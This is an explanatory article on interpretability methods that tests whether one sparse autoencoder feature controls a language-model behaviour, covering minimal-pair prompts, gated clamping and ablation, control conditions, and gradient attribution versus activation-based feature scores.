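# Testing whether a single sparse autoencoder feature controls a behaviour, using minimal-pair prompts and activation-gated interventions

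## Sparse autoencoder features and the claim that one controls a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to read its internal activity. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few components out of many thousands. Researchers call the components features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge or a bug in a program. After labelling a feature, researchers often make the stronger claim that this one feature controls some behaviour of the model. For example, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied a medical model that sometimes changes its answer when someone rewords the question, and traced part of the problem to a single feature out of about 16,000.

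One way to test whether a feature controls a behaviour is to write two prompts that differ in a single respect, so that the feature is active on only one of them, and then alter the feature only where it is active. The idea of pairing prompts comes from linguistics, and the interventions come from interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks.

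### What passes through a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it back. The running sum for each token, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream.

Information moves only forward along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vector at "bar" must be the same in both sentences because the words that determine its meaning come later. Anyone looking for a feature that tracks the meaning of "bar" would have to look at those later words.

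At the last token the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. Where a behaviour comes down to a choice between two answers, *a* and *b*, a single number captures it, the margin:

$$m = \ell(a) - \ell(b)$$

Here ℓ(*a*) is the logit of answer *a*. The margin is positive when *a* has the higher logit and negative when *b* does. It equals the difference in log-probabilities, because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, which cancels when one subtracts the logarithms. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, prefer this measure to accuracy because it is more sensitive. For example, an edit that moves the margin from 3 to 1 does not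 change the answer, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. However, a shift in the margin need not correspond to anything a user would notice.

### How an SAE rewrites a vector

Let **x** be the vector at one token and one layer. The SAE's encoder computes a feature activation for every feature, a non-negative number that says how strongly the feature is present at that token:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

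The matrix and the offset contain learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the vector that the feature contributes, scaled by its activation. Training pushes the SAE to keep the approximation close to **x** while using few features at a time. The two aims conflict, so something is always left over. That remainder is the reconstruction error:

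$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

An SAE's reconstruction error can be large. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to about a third in the error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, where the error accounted for only 1 to 15% of the variance. Yet deleting the errors in the residual stream made the model's performance on a grammar task break down, so the error evidently contains information the model depends on. Altering one feature therefore requires adding the error back unchanged, or the edit will remove much more than the feature.

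The function σ deserves a closer look, because it decides when a feature counts as active. Earlier SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out a weakness in this. When a feature is absent, the encoder's raw value tends to be low but is not always below zero, so ReLU lets small false activations through. Lowering the offset gets rid of them, at the cost of shaving the same amount off every genuine activation. Their alternative, JumpReLU, gives each feature a threshold θ of its own:

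$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 2, JumpReLU turns a raw value of 1.5 into 0 and leaves a raw value of 5 unchanged. ReLU with the offset lowered by 2 would return 0 and 3. So at any token, a JumpReLU feature is either exactly zero or active at a value above its threshold. Many single-feature studies rely on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma models.

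The word "gate" means different things in "Gated SAE" and "gated intervention". In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe an SAE whose encoder has one path that determines which features are active and another that estimates how strongly. When the two paths share weights, the encoder is equivalent to one with JumpReLU. This gate is part of the SAE and does not change the language model. In a gated intervention, the gate is a rule the experimenter adds to specify where to alter the model, and it works with any kind of SAE.

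### Ablation, clamping and steering

To alter a feature, Templeton and colleagues split **x** into the SAE's approximation and the error, give the feature a new activation, rebuild the approximation, add the original error back, and run the remaining layers on the result. Only the chosen feature's term changes, so the edit moves **x** along that feature's decoder direction. The three common interventions differ only in how far they move **x**.

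| Intervention | New vector | At a token where the feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | **x** − *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ | nothing changes |
| Clamping to a value *c* | **x** + (*c* − *f*ᵢ(**x**)) **d**ᵢ | adds *c* **d**ᵢ |
| Steering with strength α | **x** + α **d**ᵢ | adds α **d**ᵢ |

Ablation is clamping with *c* = 0, and it has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. Steering and clamping to any other value also add the feature's direction to tokens where it was inactive, unless the experimenter restricts them to tokens where the feature is already active. When the feature is already active, clamping sets its activation to a fixed value, while steering adds to the existing activation. The literature uses these terms loosely, and both Templeton and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen call their clamping "feature steering".

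These edits often use extreme values. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed activation at every token, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They report that interesting effects typically required values outside the observed range. They suspect that a feature normally fires alongside several related ones, so changing it alone takes a larger edit. At around a hundred times the maximum, the output usually became incoherent, for instance repeating one token endlessly. They also clamped features to negative values, which their encoder cannot produce.

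### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences or prompts that differ in only one chosen respect. The usual example for language models is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and a model gets it right by giving the first sentence the higher probability. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and the words in it, and pairing removes these effects from the comparison by keeping both nearly constant. BLiMP's templates sometimes produced absurd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both members of the pair are then equally absurd, so the difference between them still comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the sentences often have little structural variety. This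 is a fair objection to how far the results generalise, but it matters less for the comparison within each pair.

Interpretability researchers instead use the pair to find features that may cause a behaviour. Marks and colleagues take "The teacher" and "The teachers", both grammatical, and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The added "s" changes which verb is right, and the features that differ between the two prompts are candidate causes. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) did something similar for 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese. For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 counterparts minimally edited to remove it (replacing "is eaten" with "eats" removes a passive), and they kept the features whose activation changed most within the pairs.

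A small change to a prompt can change the activations of thousands of features, so minimal pairs narrow the search less than one might hope. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which used an SAE at each layer, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had different activations on the original input and its altered counterpart. Attributing the resulting behaviour to one of these features requires an intervention.

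### Three claims that run together

"This feature controls the behaviour" can mean any of the following:

1. The feature fires when the behaviour occurs (association).
2. Changing the feature changes the behaviour (control).
3. The feature is what normally produces the behaviour (use).

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python code, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and other errors, so they read it as a feature for mistakes in code. They tested its influence on the model separately, because in principle a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function. When they gave the model correct code and clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model printed an invented error message. When they gave it faulty code and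 clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model printed the result that the code would have given without the fault.

Those experiments support control, but whether the model relies on the feature when nobody intervenes is a separate question. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) shows that the answers to the two questions can differ widely. It re-examines a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on names the model cannot answer questions about. The published claim connects this feature to abstention, in which the model says it does not know or otherwise declines to answer. The association held up on fresh data, though not tightly, with the feature separating known from unknown names at an AUROC of 0.745 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Control also held up, since steering raised abstention on questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%.

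They then set the same feature, only at the name's last token, to a value near the highest it reaches on ordinary prompts. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Setting the feature at that token to the far higher value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points. So abstention responds to the feature's direction, but mostly at strengths the model never produces by itself. A large increase can trigger later computations that the feature's natural variation does not.

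Che and Li also swapped the feature's value between matched questions about known and unknown names. Copying the "unknown" value into the known-name question reproduced 12% of the natural difference in abstention, and the reverse swap removed 7% of it. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, though with only 148 pairs the test could have missed a modest effect. The method can detect features that a model does use. For a set of 147 subject–verb agreement features across several layers of Pythia-70M, each swap accounted for about 95% of the natural difference, but the role of a whole set is much easier to establish than the role of a single feature.

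These results show that a common rule of thumb needs a qualification. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on a given range of inputs, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. But steering a feature beyond its natural range shows at most that an unnatural value is sufficient.

The first half has its own weakness, because ablation can miss a feature that matters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two reasons. Several features may share the same information, so the behaviour can survive the removal of one, and the model may hold the information at more than one token and derive the behaviour again from there. The interventions in Jing and colleagues look like a case of this. They used a second language model to judge whether an edit made a phenomenon more or less prominent in the output, and averaged over three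 candidate features for each phenomenon. Clamping the simile features to 10 made similes more prominent in 72% of trials, against 52% for randomly chosen features. Ablating them made similes less prominent in 48% of trials, against 52% for the random features. The null result could mean that the model does not use those features for similes, or that other features compensated for the loss, and ablating one feature at a time cannot distinguish the two.

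## How the gated paired test works and what it measures

The gated paired test measures how much of the difference in a model's behaviour between two nearly identical prompts depends on one feature. Researchers have published its parts separately, in studies with different aims. Put together, they give this procedure:

1. Choose a feature and a behaviour that comes down to two competing answers. Write a minimal pair: prompt A, on which the feature fires, and prompt B, on which it is silent.
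2. Run both prompts unaltered. Record the feature's activation at every token and the margin between the two answers. The difference between the two margins is the gap to explain.
3. Run A again with the feature removed wherever it is active, and record how far the margin moves towards B's.
4. Run B again with the feature inserted at the matching token, and record how far the margin moves towards A's.
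5. Repeat the edits with control directions and on control prompts.
6. Do all of this for many pairs, since a single pair may be a fluke.

Step 3 gives a share of the gap. If *m*′ is the margin on A after the edit, then

$$\text{removal share} = \frac{m_A - m'_A}{m_A - m_B}$$

This ratio is unstable when the gap is small. If the two margins differ by only 0.1 and the edit moves one of them by 0.2, the ratio is 200%. It is safer to divide the total shift over all pairs by the total gap, and to report the shifts in logits as well.

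### The gated clamp

Let *f*ₜ be the feature's activation at token *t*, **d** its decoder direction, *c* the value the experimenter wants and τ the gate's threshold. The gated clamp is

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x}_t + (c - f_t)\,\mathbf{d} & \text{if } f_t > \tau \\ \mathbf{x}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used this edit with a threshold of zero and a negative *c* to make two small Gemma models fail questions about hazardous biology. The gate restricts the edit to places where the feature is naturally active, but *c* can still lie outside the feature's natural range. On one question, setting the feature to zero changed nothing, and the model switched confidently to a wrong answer only when they clamped the feature to about −20, a value the encoder cannot produce.

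The experimenter also chooses the gate's threshold. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, set it slightly above zero because they found that features were rarely at exactly zero. This is puzzling because they used a Gemma Scope SAE, whose JumpReLU activation function sets inactive features to exactly zero. With such an SAE, any gate threshold below the feature's own learned threshold selects the same tokens as a threshold of zero. Raising the gate threshold matters more for ReLU SAEs, which let small false activations through, or when the experimenter wants to skip weak activations.

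Ablation needs no explicit gate because it subtracts *f*ₜ**d**, which changes nothing where *f*ₜ is zero. The same is true of multiplying the activation by a constant.

This automatic gate works only if both runs include the reconstruction error or both omit it. If the edited run uses the SAE's approximation without the error while the baseline run uses the original vector, the two runs differ by −*f*ₜ**d** − **e**ₜ. The error **e**ₜ is almost never zero, so the "ablation" changes the model even at tokens where the feature is inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without it. Another option is to add the error back, as in the clamping formula in *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods. Both approaches isolate the feature, but the first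 studies a model that runs on approximations, and omitting the errors can break the behaviour under study, as it did in the grammar task of Marks and colleagues.

### The paired difference patch

Sometimes the feature is weak on B without being silent. Removing it completely from A would then take away more than the difference between the prompts. The paired difference patch removes only the excess:

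$$\mathbf{x}'_{A,t} = \mathbf{x}_{A,t} - (f_{A,t} - f_{B,t})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Sadanandan and Behzadan used this form on reworded medical questions. The patch clamps the feature on A to its value on B. If the activations are 8 on A and 3 on B, the patch subtracts 5 times the direction, while ablation would subtract 8 times. When the feature is inactive on B, the patch and ablation are identical. Che and Li's swaps between questions about known and unknown names amount to the same edit, made both ways.

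The patch needs a rule for matching tokens. If the prompts differ by a single substituted token, position 5 in one corresponds to position 5 in the other. Rewording a whole sentence breaks this correspondence, and Sadanandan and Behzadan compare the prompts only at the final token. A patch at that token alone would miss a feature that fires earlier in the prompt but is inactive by the end.

The patch also has no built-in gate. At a token where the feature is stronger on B than on A, the difference is negative and the patch adds the direction to A, even if the feature was inactive on A. An experimenter who only wants to remove the direction must restrict the patch to tokens where the feature is stronger on A than on B.

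### What gating guarantees

Suppose the feature never exceeds the threshold anywhere in a prompt. Then the gated edit leaves every vector **x**ₜ as it was. The remaining layers compute the logits from those vectors and from nothing else, so they return the same logits as before:

$$f_t \le \tau \text{ for all } t \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t \text{ for all } t \;\Rightarrow\; m' = m$$

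The derivation uses no property of **d** or *c*. A random vector multiplied by a thousand would also have no effect on prompt B if it were applied through the same gate. So when a gated edit changes the answer on A but has no effect on B, the gate guarantees the result on B, which is therefore not evidence that the feature is specific to the behaviour.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) ablates sets of features on ungrammatical and well-formed sentences and compares the results with those for random sets of equal size. A set passes if ablating it raises the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than ablating random sets does, and if its effect on well-formed sentences is small and not significantly different from that of the random sets. The first requirement is a real test, but features that don't fire on well-formed sentences meet the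 second automatically, so the second is informative only to the extent that the features fire on those sentences.

The guaranteed zeros also shrink the average effect. If the gate stays closed on half the prompts in a test set, the average over the whole set is half the average over the prompts where it opened. Researchers should therefore report the effect on prompts where the gate opened separately, along with the number of those prompts.

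Silent prompts are still useful for checking the code. The logits with and without the edit must match except for rounding, and a larger difference indicates a bug, such as a missing error term. They may differ once the model starts generating text, because the feature may fire on a generated token and the edit then takes effect from that point on.

### Controls that can fail

Only prompts on which the edit changes the model's activations can provide evidence of specificity. The most direct control is an active non-target prompt, on which the feature fires but which does not call for the behaviour. For example, suppose a feature fires on plural nouns and seems to control the choice between "is" and "are". The prompt "He bought two tickets to" contains a plural noun, but the next word need not agree with it. If ablation disturbs the model's predictions here as much as it disturbs the choice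 of verb, the feature does something broader than agreement. The feature's activation on the control prompt should be about as high as on A, since ablating an activation of 1 makes an edit only an eighth as large as ablating an activation of 8.

Another possibility is that the feature only marks when to intervene, and any change of that size would have altered the answer. Farrell and colleagues raised the concern that, in their own method, the encoder might be detecting hazardous biology while the large clamp disrupts the model's activity in no particular way. To test this, they kept the gate but changed the direction, clamping a randomly chosen feature wherever the original one fired. This weakened the effect considerably in one of their two models but not in the other, so each case has to be tested separately.

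For an ablation, the corresponding control subtracts a random vector of length *f*ₜ‖**d**‖ at the same tokens. Some studies instead ablate a different feature by its own activation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature under test with a random one from the same SAE whose average activation, when active, is within a factor of two of the tested feature's. This matches the typical size of the edit but not its location, because the control feature may fire at different tokens. If it is inactive at the tokens that matter, ablating it is also guaranteed to have no effect, which makes the feature under test look more important by comparison.

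The remaining control keeps the direction and drops the gate. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp a feature at every token, including the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that precedes the text. If this ungated clamp changes the answer on B as much as on A, the direction has a general effect on the answer that depends little on where the feature normally fires. The comparison has to account for the size of each intervention, because in a 20-token prompt where the feature fires once, the gated clamp alters one vector and the ungated clamp alters 20. *AxBench* also tries a version that clamps a feature only where its activation is below the target. This gate opens where the feature is weak or absent, so it can only strengthen the feature.

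### Where the change goes, and why a feature's gate cannot insert it

A gate limits where the experimenter makes the change, but not how far its effects spread. At every later layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edit at "tickets" can alter the vectors at all the words that follow, including words where the feature was inactive. The margin is measured at the last token, so if the feature fires only on an earlier word, its entire effect on the margin passes through attention.

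Hoang and colleagues point out that the decoder direction determines the immediate change but not how that change moves through the later layers. An edit to one feature at one layer may change hundreds of features a few layers later. The test can therefore show that the answer depends on the feature being present at those tokens, but not that the feature produces the answer there or does so on its own.

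A feature's own gate also allows only half of the experiment. The feature is inactive on prompt B, so the gate stays closed and nothing can be inserted. The simplest alternative is to find the token in A where the feature fires and add the feature's direction at the matching token in B. Another is to gate on a different feature, as Khoriaty and colleagues do in one of their methods. When any of several hazardous-biology features fires, they clamp a separate feature associated with refusal. An experimenter could similarly insert a feature wherever some other feature, active on both prompts, marks the right place.

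*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) treats the two halves as tests of necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is measured by how much evidence for a relation, such as one word being the opposite of another, disappears when the relation's features are ablated where it is present. Sufficiency is measured by how much evidence appears when the same features are injected into neutral inputs. The study measures that evidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the relation from the model's activity, and explicitly makes no claim about the model's own output. The margin between two answers does measure the output, since it is calculated from the model's own logits.

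### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The feature is active at one token of prompt A, with an activation of 8, and is inactive throughout prompt B.

| Run | Margin on A | Margin on B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Feature ablated | +0.8 | −1.0 (guaranteed) |
| Feature inserted at 8 | not run | −0.4 |
| Random direction of equal length, same gate | +1.7 | −1.0 (guaranteed) |

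The gap between prompts A and B is 3.0. Ablating the feature lowers the margin on A by 1.2, so 40% of the gap depends on the feature when everything else about prompt A stays in place. The other 60% remains after ablation. The margin on A is still positive, at +0.8, so the model still ranks the same answer higher.

Inserting the feature into the model's run on prompt B at its natural strength, and changing nothing else, raises the margin by 0.6, or 20% of the gap between B and A. Again the answer stays the same.

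The random direction lowers the margin on A by 0.3, or 10% of the gap. That much of the feature's 1.2 drop seems to come from disturbing the token at all, which leaves 0.9, or 30% of the gap, specific to the feature's direction. This correction is rough because it assumes that general damage and the feature's own effect add together, and because it relies on one random direction, when another might have raised the margin. In practice the experimenter would test many random directions and check whether 1.2 lies outside the range of their effects. Nobody in the example inserted a random direction into B to correct the 20% from insertion, so that figure should be compared with the uncorrected 40%, not the corrected 30%.

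Removal and insertion give different results because part of the feature's effect depends on the other differences between the prompts, treated here as one factor. Adding only the feature to B raises the margin by 0.6. Adding only the other differences raises it by 1.8, from −1.0 to +0.8, since B with all the other differences is the same as A without the feature. These two effects add up to 2.4, but the full gap is 3.0. The missing 0.6 appears only when the feature and the other differences are present together. Removing the feature from A therefore lowers the margin by 1.2, its separate effect plus the joint one, while inserting it into B adds only the separate effect. This might happen, for example, if a later attention layer reads from that token only in the context of the rest of prompt A.

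The two results can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a second feature in A carries the same information, removing the first may barely change the behaviour, while inserting it into B, where neither feature is present, may change it a lot.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that the effects of features add exactly if the rest of the model responds affinely, meaning that the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activity. Removal and insertion of the same amount would then always agree. Real models depart from this to varying degrees. Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at a token, removed hundreds of different subsets and checked how well the sum of the individual effects predicted the result. In all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the typical prompt showed some variation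 that individual effects could not explain. The unexplained share was only about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, and in each of the three main models it was larger for factual recall than for agreement. These figures describe features within one prompt. The other active features may vary much more between two different prompts, so removal and insertion could well disagree by a large amount even where Ma and colleagues found little interaction.

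### Why activation patterns cannot replace the intervention

Steps 1 and 2 already give suggestive evidence, since the margin is high when the feature is on and low when it is off. With enough pairs, one could compute a strong correlation. But Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this kind of evidence does not, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

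Let *H* be the model's activity at the SAE's layer, *F*(*H*) the output of interest and Δ(*H*) the change that the intervention makes. Guo and colleagues study the intervention's first-order effect, which they call its attribution:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

The gradient ∇*F* measures how much the output would change for a tiny increase in each number in *H*. Multiplying it by the edit and averaging over prompts predicts the edit's average effect, provided the gradient stays roughly constant between the original and edited values of *H*.

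Their argument is easiest to follow with two prompts, whose activity is **x**₁ and **x**₂. Pick a direction **v** at right angles to the line between them. Now imagine a second model whose output is

$$F_s(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + s\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1)$$

The added term is zero at both **x**₁ and **x**₂, so the two models give identical outputs on both prompts, and any correlation or ranking computed from those prompts is also identical. But the effect of moving the activity one unit along **v** differs between the models by *s*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The observations therefore don't determine the size or the sign of the intervention's effect.

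Adding prompts helps only slowly, because the observed differences in activity among *n* prompts cover at most *n* − 1 dimensions, out of the thousands that a model has at each token. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most eleven prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. In all four models they studied, a median of more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the directions that the prompts covered. For ablation, the median was above 99%.

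Guo and colleagues accept the objection that these alternative models are imaginary and that a researcher can compute the one real model's gradient or run the edit. The practical lesson of the proof is that the missing information has to come from inside the model or from an intervention, because activation patterns do not contain it.

If the vectors for A and B in a minimal pair differed only by the feature's own contribution, ablating the feature on A would reproduce B's vectors exactly, and the effect would have to equal the whole gap. A good minimal pair is meant to approximate this, but real pairs remain far from it because thousands of other features usually change too.

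### How an ablation's effect splits in two

An ablation removes a different amount on each prompt, depending on how active the feature is. Let *z* be the feature's activation (scaled by the length of its decoder direction) and Γ the model's sensitivity, meaning how fast the output rises as activity moves along the feature's direction. For an ablation at one token, Guo and colleagues split the attribution into

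$$\alpha = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}[z]\;\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]}_{\text{mean-activation term}} \;\; \underbrace{-\,\mathrm{cov}(z, \Gamma)}_{\text{covariance term}}$$

and they add up such terms when the ablation covers several tokens. The mean-activation term is the effect one would predict by removing the average amount from a prompt of average sensitivity. The covariance corrects for the fact that the model may be more, or less, sensitive to the feature on the prompts where it fires.

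In one of their examples, a feature has activation 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is the square of the activation divided by 4. The sensitivity is half the activation, so it is 0 where the feature is inactive and 1 where it is active. The average activation is 1 and the average sensitivity is 0.5, which gives a mean-activation term of −0.5. The covariance term is also −0.5, because the feature is active exactly where the model is sensitive to it. The attribution is the sum of the two terms, −1.

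In the same example, ablating the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0 on the half of the prompts where it is active and changes nothing on the other half, so the true average effect is −0.5. The gradient's first-order estimate overstates this effect by a factor of two because the output becomes less sensitive to the feature as the feature is removed. Attribution is a good way to choose which ablations to run, but it doesn't replace them.

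The covariance matters more when a feature fires rarely. Its ratio to the mean-activation term is the correlation between *z* and Γ, multiplied by each variable's standard deviation divided by its mean. For a feature that is either off or at a fixed value, the standard deviation of *z* divided by its mean is 1 if the feature fires on half the prompts and about 10 if it fires on 1% of them. Most SAE features fire rarely, so estimating a feature's importance from the model's average sensitivity over all prompts, including those where the feature is off, can be badly wrong.

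### Measurements on four models

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. They selected features using a statistical importance score computed from activations. Then they ablated each feature and compared the actual change in the answer's log-probability with two predictions, one from the gradient on that prompt and one from a linear probe. The probe is a straight line fitted between the feature's score at the final token and the output, and its slope gives the predicted effect of an edit.

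| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of feature and task | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Covariance term larger than mean-activation term | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| Covariance term reverses the predicted sign | 26% | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Gradient predicts the sign of the real effect | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe predicts the sign of the real effect | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

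The probe does worse than chance partly because it reads the feature only at the final token. If the feature is inactive there, the probe predicts zero, even if the feature was active earlier, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens mostly fixed this problem, but the sign of their predictions still differed from the attribution's in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average, and they still overstated the size of the effect.

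The gradient predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but at only 0.60 and 0.57 on the two Gemma models.

An example from Gemma-2-9B shows that the importance score can be a poor guide to which feature to test. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature with the highest importance score hardly changed that. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this case after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They also checked, across 28 combinations of model and task, how often each method ranked first the feature with the strongest response to steering per unit of displacement. When they steered by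 each feature's highest observed activation, the attribution was right in 16 combinations and the importance score in 3, about as many as random choice would get right.

The gradient's advantage depends on the size of the edit. At that same displacement, the attribution had the right sign for about 95% or more of the features selected by importance score. At five times the displacement, it was off by more than half its own size for 65 to 74% of them. Many published steering experiments use edits at least that large, and their effects can be measured reliably only by running the intervention.

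## Choosing a feature and building prompt pairs that switch it

The gated paired test needs a feature to test and pairs of prompts that switch it on and off. Researchers usually find the feature by comparing activations on two sets of text, one with the concept or behaviour of interest and one without. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, looked for features linked to step-by-step reasoning in this way. They took each feature's highest activation in each text and computed a standardised difference, known as Cohen's *d*:

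$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two averages, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets. If a feature's highest activation averages 5 on reasoning text and 3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2, then *d* is 1. They ranked all the features by *d* and kept the top 100 as candidates. The candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and texts.

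Even at a *d* of 0.8, which statisticians call a large effect, the two sets overlap a good deal. If both follow a bell curve and *d* is 1, a random reasoning text activates the feature more strongly than a random other text only 76% of the time. Ranking features by the average difference within minimal pairs is more precise, because most of the variation between texts cancels out.

### Separate prompts for choosing and testing

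An SAE has thousands of candidate features, so the one at the top of a ranking is there partly by chance. Suppose that none of 16,384 features differed between the members of a pair, and that their measured average differences varied only through independent, normally distributed noise. The largest average would still be about four standard errors above zero. With 50 pairs, four standard errors is more than half a standard deviation of the individual differences, which looks like a sizeable effect. On 50 new pairs, the same feature's average difference would be about zero.

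Using the same data to choose a hypothesis and test it is called "double dipping". *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a statistical review, traces warnings about it to the 1940s and notes that it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. *Valuing Winners* (2026) simulated a related problem, in which an experimenter picks the best-performing option in a randomised experiment and estimates its effect from the same data. The overestimate was largest when samples were small, noise was high and options were nearly tied, all of which are likely at the top of a feature ranking. Splitting the sample brought the bias close to zero but left less data for both choosing and estimating. When one option was clearly ahead, the correction was usually unnecessary.

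Guo and colleagues chose their features on 7,063 prompts and measured every gradient and intervention on 1,755 others. Anything else the experimenter tunes, such as the gate's threshold or the strength of an edit, should also be tuned on prompts separate from those used for measurement. Jørgensen and Hansen, who matched features to topics on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, tuned their method on one layer and seven of the site's forums, then also ran it on a second layer and four other forums.

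The test prompts need different wording from the prompts used to choose the feature. If all the prompts share a template and are split at random, a feature that responds to the template's wording would score well on both halves.

### Input features and output features

A feature can rank highly on fresh prompts and still have little influence on what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular words. They score every feature on both roles.

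Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens, chosen with the logit lens. This shortcut applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into logits, directly to the feature's decoder direction. The 20 tokens with the highest logits are the ones the direction would promote most if no layers came between it and the output.

The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest activation they recorded. Then they check whether the listed tokens have become likely:

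$$S_{out} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here *p* is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, *r* is that token's rank, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size.

For example, a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

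Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that commonly goes with the one they detected. For instance, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

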